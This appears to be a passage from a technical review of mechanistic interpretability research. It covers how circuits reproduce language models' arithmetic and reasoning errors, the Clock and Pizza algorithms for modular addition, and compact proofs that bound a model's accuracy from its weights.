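Zhang and colleagues searched for the missing part among 3,574 possible additions to the hand-built circuit, each one attention head at one position in the prompt, and chose 63. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer right answers. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell somewhat more, by 0.85 percentage points.

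To test whether any larger circuit would reproduce more errors simply because it contains more of the model, the researchers tried random additions with the same structure. These reproduced only 17 to 41% of the errors. The researchers also tried adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name, Courtney in the example, which makes the circuit choose that name more often without adding any mechanism. With the constant set so that the circuit lost the same number of right answers, it reproduced 20.4% of the errors.

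The researchers then found that the restored heads bring in information about the object. This information changes how other heads, which are in the hand-built circuit and stop the model from copying the repeated name, work. When the researchers replaced it with what the heads would have read if the object had been "snack", the model gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. An earlier study, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), had already found that the same circuit differs most from the model when the object is romantic, such as "kiss" or "necklace". The object plays no role in the account of how the model succeeds, so nobody could have predicted these errors from that account.

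The extension includes a second route to error, in which five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, making later heads less likely to retrieve it. Patching only this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

### Subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B

The study covers only subtraction. The researchers left out addition because the tested model made only seven errors on the addition problems. Even if a circuit reproduced all seven, the 95% confidence interval for its error agreement would extend down to 59%. They also left out Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, which write numbers digit by digit, because the test requires single-token answers.

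The search for subtraction circuits used 17,424 problems, of which Llama-3.1-8B got 849 wrong (4.9%). The test of those circuits used another 1,000 problems, of which the model got 56 wrong. The candidate answers were the numbers from 0 to 99. Activations outside a circuit were replaced with those from a problem with other, randomly chosen numbers.

These circuits are almost perfect by the standard measures. Zhang and colleagues calculated faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and took the area under the resulting curve. It was 0.9954, which is 0.0036 less than the 0.999 that perfect faithfulness at every size would give. However, half of the area under the curve comes from circuits with more than half of the model's connections, and circuits that large are unlikely to fail. If the whole shortfall came from circuits with less than 2% of the connections,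 those circuits would fall short of perfect faithfulness by 19% on average.

These scores are also a poor guide to the errors, because a circuit that matched all 944 right answers in the test and none of the 56 errors would still agree with the model 94.4% of the time. The researchers plot agreement on right and wrong answers separately for each size, but the individual results they discuss are for the science questions. With 56 errors, any curve for the wrong answers is imprecise, since a measured agreement of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 37% to 63%.

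The close-call reply may still hold for subtraction. Only 20 of the 56 errors could be paired with a right answer of similar closeness, probably because the model is rarely right by so small a margin. A better test would reserve half of the 849 errors from the search problems, which would narrow the uncertainty to about 5 points either way.

### Do wrong sums lack matching neurons?

Nikankin and colleagues asked why Llama3-8B gets some arithmetic problems wrong. If the model answers by combining many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, it might fail because too few neurons match the problem. Or enough neurons might match, but respond too weakly or contribute too little to the right answer.

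The researchers compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. They counted the heuristic neurons whose rules fit each prompt, and the prompts the model got wrong had more of them on average. They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons contributed to the right answer's logit, a total that reflects both how active each neuron was and what it writes. This total was slightly higher for the prompts the model answered correctly.

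So knowing which rules apply to a sum is not enough to predict whether the model will solve it. The strength of each neuron matters too, and even that separated the two groups only slightly. One reason may be that the measurement covers the right answer alone. The model answers 85 instead of 95 if 85 has the higher logit, however strong the support for 95 is. The quantity to calculate for such an error is the difference

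$$D = \sum_u n_u\,\big(w_u \cdot e_{95} - w_u \cdot e_{85}\big)$$

where $n_u$ is the value of neuron $u$, $w_u$ is the vector it writes, and $e_{95}$ and $e_{85}$ are the directions from which the final matrix reads the two logits. A neuron that favours every number ending in 5 adds the same amount to both logits and drops out. What remains are mostly the neurons that distinguish sums in the nineties from sums in the eighties, and one would look among them for the cause of the mistake.

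### Errors of exactly 10

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the 19.5% of sums that GPT-J got wrong. The model answered a little more than half of them with a number. Of those numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected the natural explanation for answers that are 10 too low, which is that the model failed to carry from the units. Such errors should occur mainly when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not significantly more common there than other errors were. Too little data is an unlikely reason for this result, because there were at least 400 errors of this size. With random digits, 45% of sums have a carry from the units. If missed carries caused most of the errors, the share of these errors with a carry would be close to 100%, and the test would almost certainly have detected the difference.

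They looked instead at how the model turns the encoded sum into an answer. Across the candidates from 0 to 198, the final logits rise and fall most strongly with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. The logits also tend to decline as the candidates get larger, so the lower of the two tends to score higher. This fits the errors but describes them more than it explains them, because the final logits directly determine the answer. An experiment could go further by cancelling the decline, adding to each logit a small amount proportional to its candidate number. Answers that are 10 too low and 10 too high should then become about equally common.

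The rule that combines a rough size with an exact last digit predicts that nearly all wrong answers are off by 10. In GPT-J, 73.6% of the numerical wrong answers are off by that amount. The rule also predicts that answers 10 too high and 10 too low are equally common if the size estimate is right on average. An estimate that is 0.3 too low on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, would produce the shares that Kantamneni and Tegmark observed. This is a new calculation, and it assumes that half of GPT-J's wrong answers are numbers. But it adjusts two values to fit two results, so the match is no evidence for the rule, and the other 26.4% of numerical errors don't fit the rule.

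Errors in longer additions are harder to explain by a rough estimate of the total, because a slightly wrong estimate would produce near misses. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) gave Llama 3 8B sums of seven numbers and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a typical mistake is 633 or 823, not 831.

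Their comparison test supports the same conclusion. They asked the model which of two numbers was larger when the numbers differed in only one digit. The model was wrong in 8% of cases when the hundreds digit differed, 6% when the units digit did and 3% when the tens digit did. If the model compared sizes, a difference in the hundreds should have been the easiest to detect.

Levy and Geva conclude that the model represents each digit on its own circle. When they rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should change 375 to 325, the model gave the exact expected number in only 10 to 15% of cases, although about half of the results were close. The circles therefore influence the answer, but other representations may well contribute.

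*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers another explanation, in which the model often represents the right carry as a continuous quantity, but noise pushes it across a rounding boundary when the model selects a digit. If so, wrong digits should be off by one, and a 0 should rarely become a 9, because the two are far apart in the model's representation. The evidence comes from probes and visualisations and does not locate the computation in a circuit. *Close enough?* (2026) examines whether the same kind of noise explains errors in multiplication.

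### A procedure for testing an account on errors

Several of these accounts predict answers that are off by 10, so finding many such errors doesn't favour any one of them. To tell them apart, a tester has to look for sums on which their predictions differ.

1. **Collect the errors.** Run the full model on many sums and divide them into right and wrong before looking at any circuit. Count answers that aren't numbers separately. If the model makes too few errors, use a harder range of sums, because 100 errors are needed to measure error agreement to within about 10 points. Keep the errors used to find a circuit apart from those used to test it.

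2. **Sort them by size and digit.** Record how far each answer is from the right one, in which direction, and which digits changed. For long sums, also check whether the model shifted one of the numbers by a place. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) attributes 87.9% of the addition errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro to such shifts and to carry mistakes in borderline cases.

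3. **Write down what each account predicts.** It helps to choose sums such as 62 + 41 = 103, where the tens digit of the answer is 0 and the units produce no carry. For a model that writes the whole answer as one token, the accounts imply different mistakes in the tens:

| Account | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Rough size plus exact last digit | 93 or 113 |
| A separate circle for each digit | 113 or 193 |
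| Digits that slip by one, with 0 and 9 far apart | 113 |
| An extra carry from the units | 113 |

An answer of 113 is no help here. If the model often answers 93, that supports the rough size, and 193 supports separate circles.

4. **Score the exact answers.** For a circuit, report agreement on right answers and on errors, together with the number of each, the circuit's size and the type of ablation. Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this at several sizes fixed in advance, since the gap may exist only at some of them. They also suggest recording how often the circuit is wrong in any way when the model is wrong. A circuit that fails on the same sums but gives other wrong answers has a different fault from one that gets those sums right.

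5. **Compare with a baseline that only matches the error rate.** *AI-rithmetic* finds that borderline carry mistakes are largely consistent with a fixed chance $p$ of failing at each borderline carry. With $n$ of them, the model avoids such mistakes with probability $(1-p)^n$. This can predict accuracy well without predicting which of two equally difficult sums the model will get wrong.

A program that erred on a random tenth of the sums, and drew its errors from GPT-J's own distribution of error sizes, would match the model's error rate and error sizes but reproduce only about 3% of its numerical errors. If a program were given a list of the sums GPT-J gets wrong and always answered 10 too low on those, it would reproduce 45.7%. An account therefore shouldn't get credit for matching error sizes if it has to be given the list of failed sums.

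A simple output correction is a more demanding baseline. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Zhang and colleagues took a circuit for the harder science questions and added a fixed amount to each answer option's logit. On 169 held-out questions, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on right answers rose from 59.3% to 70.3%. A tester should fit the same kind of correction to an arithmetic circuit before crediting an added head or neuron with explaining the errors.

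6. **Try to repair the errors.** A circuit could reproduce a wrong answer for the wrong reason, so even high error agreement doesn't establish the mechanism. If the account blames a weak group of neurons for the 85 in "36 + 59 =", raising those neurons to the level they reach on similar sums that the model solves should turn the answer into 95. The same change should leave the sums that the model already gets right as they were.

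## Proving how accurate a model is

One way to prove a guarantee such as "this model answers at least 99% of all possible sums correctly" is to run the model on every sum. For two numbers from 0 to 99, this takes 10,000 runs and requires no understanding of the model. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to run.

A proof can derive a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, with much less computation than running every input. This is the most demanding use of a mechanistic account, because the proof must assume that anything the account leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. Researchers have produced such proofs only for very small transformers, and much of the groundwork comes from studies of a simpler kind of addition.

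### Addition that wraps around

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number $p$. On a clock, $p$ is 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on this task with $p = 113$. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

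They found that it works in three steps:

1. The embeddings place $a$ and $b$ on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round $k$ times.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two positions into the position of $a + b$ on each circle.
3. The output weights compare this position with that of every possible answer $c$.

Apart from a weight for each circle, the logit for $c$ is

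$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The network used the original form of the Clock algorithm, in which every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. Its frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and four other networks trained from different random weights used three or four frequencies each.

The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and the network's loss fell when the researchers replaced the logits with this sum. Removing the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform worse than guessing, while removing all the other frequencies improved its performance.

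The account also showed that the circuit began forming long before test accuracy rose. The network first memorised its training pairs and began to solve new ones only after about 10,000 passes through them, a delayed jump called grokking. When Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions did with only the five frequencies, they found that the circuit had been forming since about pass 1,400. Accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. The measures can therefore explain a jump in accuracy, but Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when one would happen.

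### Why the network needs several circles

One circle would be enough if the network could read it perfectly, as with the large circle in GPT-J. With $k = 1$, the right answer's logit is only $1 - \cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.0015$ higher than its neighbours'. If an approximation can change any logit by up to $e$, the right answer is guaranteed to keep the highest logit only when $2e$ is smaller than this gap, so even errors of 0.0008 would be too large.

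A different single frequency doesn't help. On the circle with $k = 14$, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so the highest-scoring wrong answer is now 8 away from the right answer, and the difference in score is again 0.0015. But on the circle with $k = 35$, eight steps end almost opposite the starting point, so adding the scores from the two circles puts this wrong answer well behind the right one.

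The table shows a new calculation for all five frequencies with equal weights:

| Distance from right answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total | Lead of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 | 6.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 | 3.60 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
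| 22 | −0.15 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2.39 | 2.61 |

The smallest lead over any wrong answer is 2.41, for answers 16 away. Five copies of the circle with $k = 1$ would give a lead of only 0.008, so using different frequencies makes it about 300 times larger. (The network actually gives frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times the weight of the others. The closest rival is then 22 away, and the lead is still about half of the top score.)

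Each logit can now be wrong by up to 1.2 without changing the answer. On the same scale, a formula that explains 95% of the variance has a typical error of about 0.36, well below that limit. But this is an average over 1.4 million logits, so a few errors could still be larger than 1.2. A good fit is therefore strong evidence for the algorithm, but it doesn't prove how accurate the network is.

### The Clock and the Pizza

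Networks that add equally well can use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition with $p = 59$. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed to give both numbers the same weight. Networks of both kinds reached 100% accuracy on pairs they hadn't seen in training.

The Clock needs products such as $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$ to add two angles. Ordinary attention can supply them, because its weights depend on the numbers and multiply vectors that also depend on the numbers. Fixed attention can only average the two vectors. The network with fixed attention therefore works with the point halfway between $a$ and $b$ on each circle:

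$$\text{midpoint} = \cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\left(\cos\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p},\ \sin\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint identifies the answer. The regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza, which gave the algorithm its name. Its logits are

$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

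The extra factor makes the Pizza weak on numbers that lie opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. With $p = 59$ no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the worst pairs on a given circle, the factor reduces that circle's signal to 2.7% of its full strength, so the answer depends mostly on the other circles.

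Zhong and colleagues used several measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to a slight change in the vector for $a$ with how it responds to one in the vector for $b$. A Pizza uses only the average of the two vectors, so the two effects are nearly the same. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, compared with its variation over all pairs. It is low in a Pizza because the difference largely determines that logit.

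Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, found the same periodic patterns in networks whose internal weights could take only two or three values, but couldn't establish which of the two candidate algorithms they used, since both rely on circles. There are also other candidates. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy had clearly circular embeddings. The share was between 6% and 12% in networks with two to four layers.

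### Which claims the difference changes

There are only 3,481 input pairs when $p = 59$. The claim that a network answers all of them correctly doesn't depend on whether the network is a Clock or a Pizza.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers being added. In the Clock network, accuracy with one circle didn't depend on that difference. Predicting which sums will fail first after compressing a network therefore requires knowing its algorithm.

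Even the name "Pizza" can be too coarse. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied 151 networks with fixed attention. In the one it examined most closely, the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 98%, so anyone who had looked only at the logits would have chosen the wrong algorithm.

The cause is a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice its main one. It contributes a term proportional to

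$$-\cos\frac{2\pi k(a-b)}{p}\,\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The first cosine is close to −1 when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the main circle, so this term supports the right answer most where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. Zhong and colleagues noticed extra circles that could play this role, but found that they had little effect on their network's final predictions. Identifying which sums are fragile in a particular network therefore requires measuring these extra frequencies in that network.

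### One description for both algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you recover a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

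With $p = 66$, 6 steps along the number line make one full turn of the circle for a neuron with frequency 11. The neuron can therefore respond exactly to a number's remainder after division by 6, but it can't distinguish numbers that are 6 apart. With $p = 67$, a prime, 6 steps make slightly less than a full turn, so the neuron responds slightly differently to numbers that are 6 apart. McCracken and colleagues call a group of numbers that produce similar responses an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different group, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them.

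They found this pattern in ordinary MLPs as well as Clock and Pizza networks, with one to four layers. They also proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks $m$ frequencies at random and weights them equally, the right answer leads every rival by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $p = 113$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this requires six frequencies and guarantees a lead of 0.6. A modulus ten times as large requires only eight. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of $p$.

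The shared description is detailed enough to predict how many circles a network will need, but it doesn't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, so it can't predict which sums a network will get wrong after losing a circle. Whether the two count as the same algorithm therefore depends on the claim being made.

### What the MLP does in a Pizza network

The midpoint's direction is half the angle of $a + b$, so the MLP has to double it. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, and had checked that description by running the MLP on every pair. For $p = 59$ and an MLP with 512 neurons, this check takes about 228 million multiplications for one of the MLP's weight matrices. This approach doesn't explain how the MLP works, and the computation required grows with the number of possible inputs.

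Yip and colleagues found a shorter description. Each neuron has a main frequency and a phase $\phi$, the angle at which its input is largest. The phase of what it writes is almost exactly $2\phi$. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over all neurons with one frequency approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\left(0,\ \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p}+\phi\Big)\right)\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kc}{p}+2\phi\Big)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

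The left side contains the half angle, and the right side contains the full angle. Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position, and its weights determine the rectangle's width.

This let the researchers bound the MLP's error without running it on every pair. They only needed to add up one term per neuron, using the fact that the curve is never steeper than 2. The bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. The bound is so loose because it is calculated as if the errors of all the rectangles pointed the same way, when many of them cancel.

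A bound below 100% shows that the integral describes part of what the MLP does, but it does not guarantee the network's accuracy. A rough calculation for the main network assumes that its four main frequencies count equally and that each can add at most 1 to a logit. It ignores the second frequencies and the weaker signal from opposite numbers. Under these assumptions, the right answer leads every rival by at least 2.1, and errors of the proven size could reduce that lead by up to 2.8, which is enough to change the answer. The description of the MLP is nevertheless very nearly right, since errors of the actual size could reduce the lead by only about 0.2.

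### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did obtain guaranteed accuracies, but on an easier task, outputting the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers have one attention head and no MLP, and 151 of them averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to.

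Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that calculates a number from a network's weights. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The researchers write the argument once and run the program on each network.

The program uses the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation. But mean ablation fills in average values, while a proof in effect fills in whatever values do the most damage, so a circuit can easily pass a mean-ablation test and fail as a proof.

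One of the shorter proofs checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. To certify the input (12, 50, 7, 31), for example, it checks inputs such as (12, 50, 12, 31) and (7, 50, 7, 31), which keep the largest number and the last one. The network's structure guarantees that if the network answers all of these correctly, it also answers the original correctly. If the network fails on any of them, the proof counts the original as wrong, even though the network may well get it right.

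The shortest proofs use more of the explanation. Since attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, they treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst of them. The averages over the 151 networks were:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
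| Also group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The next reduction in work is much smaller and lowers the proven accuracy by 25 points.

The last two rows show how much small improvements in reasoning matter. Suppose the lead of the right answer includes two terms, $y$ and $-y$, where $y$ is a number from 0 to 63. They always cancel. But a proof that uses the worst case of each term separately takes 0 for the first and −63 for the second, as if $y$ could be 0 and 63 at once. Regrouping the terms before finding the worst case avoids this.

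Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. A bound can therefore also measure how good an explanation is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using compact proofs this way, because the tightness of the bound reflects the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof reflects its simplicity. They list two other papers that use the method, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025).

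### How small errors add up

The largest obstacle Gross and colleagues identify is noise, meaning small differences between the network and the explanation that follow no known pattern. Suppose each of 512 neurons could change the right answer's lead by 0.01 in either direction. If the signs are random, the total change is typically about 0.23, far less than a lead of 2.41. But a proof has to allow for all 512 errors reducing the lead, by a total of 5.12, which is more than the lead itself. Proving a tighter bound would require showing why the errors cancel, and there may be no short explanation.

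This happened even in the transformers with a single attention head. The table of attention scores was very simple, with one pattern about 620 times as strong as the next. The table is the product of several weight matrices, and the researchers tried to save work by simplifying each matrix separately. In the worst case, the small errors from each simplification multiplied into an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guaranteed accuracy trivial.

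### How far this is from a language model

The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied have 8,320 weights, about a millionth as many as Llama3-8B. They also lack the MLPs and normalisation steps found in every layer of Llama. Yip and colleagues studied a single MLP, in a network whose algorithm researchers already knew. In Llama, errors could compound over 32 layers, and no one can yet fully explain how its MLPs add numbers.

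A small network might be studied in place of a large one if both use the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. The test alters parts of each network that don't affect the task, then checks whether one can still tell from the internal representations which network an altered version came from. On a name-completion task, the test indicated that Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters work alike. Sun and Toneva did not test arithmetic. A positive result on arithmetic could save much of the work of finding an explanation, but the bound would still have to come from the large model's own weights.

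For most claims about a large model's accuracy, random testing is better than a proof. If a model solves 3,000 randomly chosen ten-digit sums without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.1% of such sums. Random testing needs no account of the mechanism, but it can miss failures on rare kinds of sum, such as those with long carry cascades. Gross and colleagues suggest a possible compromise, which is to argue from the weights but assume that unexplained errors behave typically instead of as badly as possible. This would give an estimate based on the mechanism, but the estimate could still be wrong if the errors were not typical.
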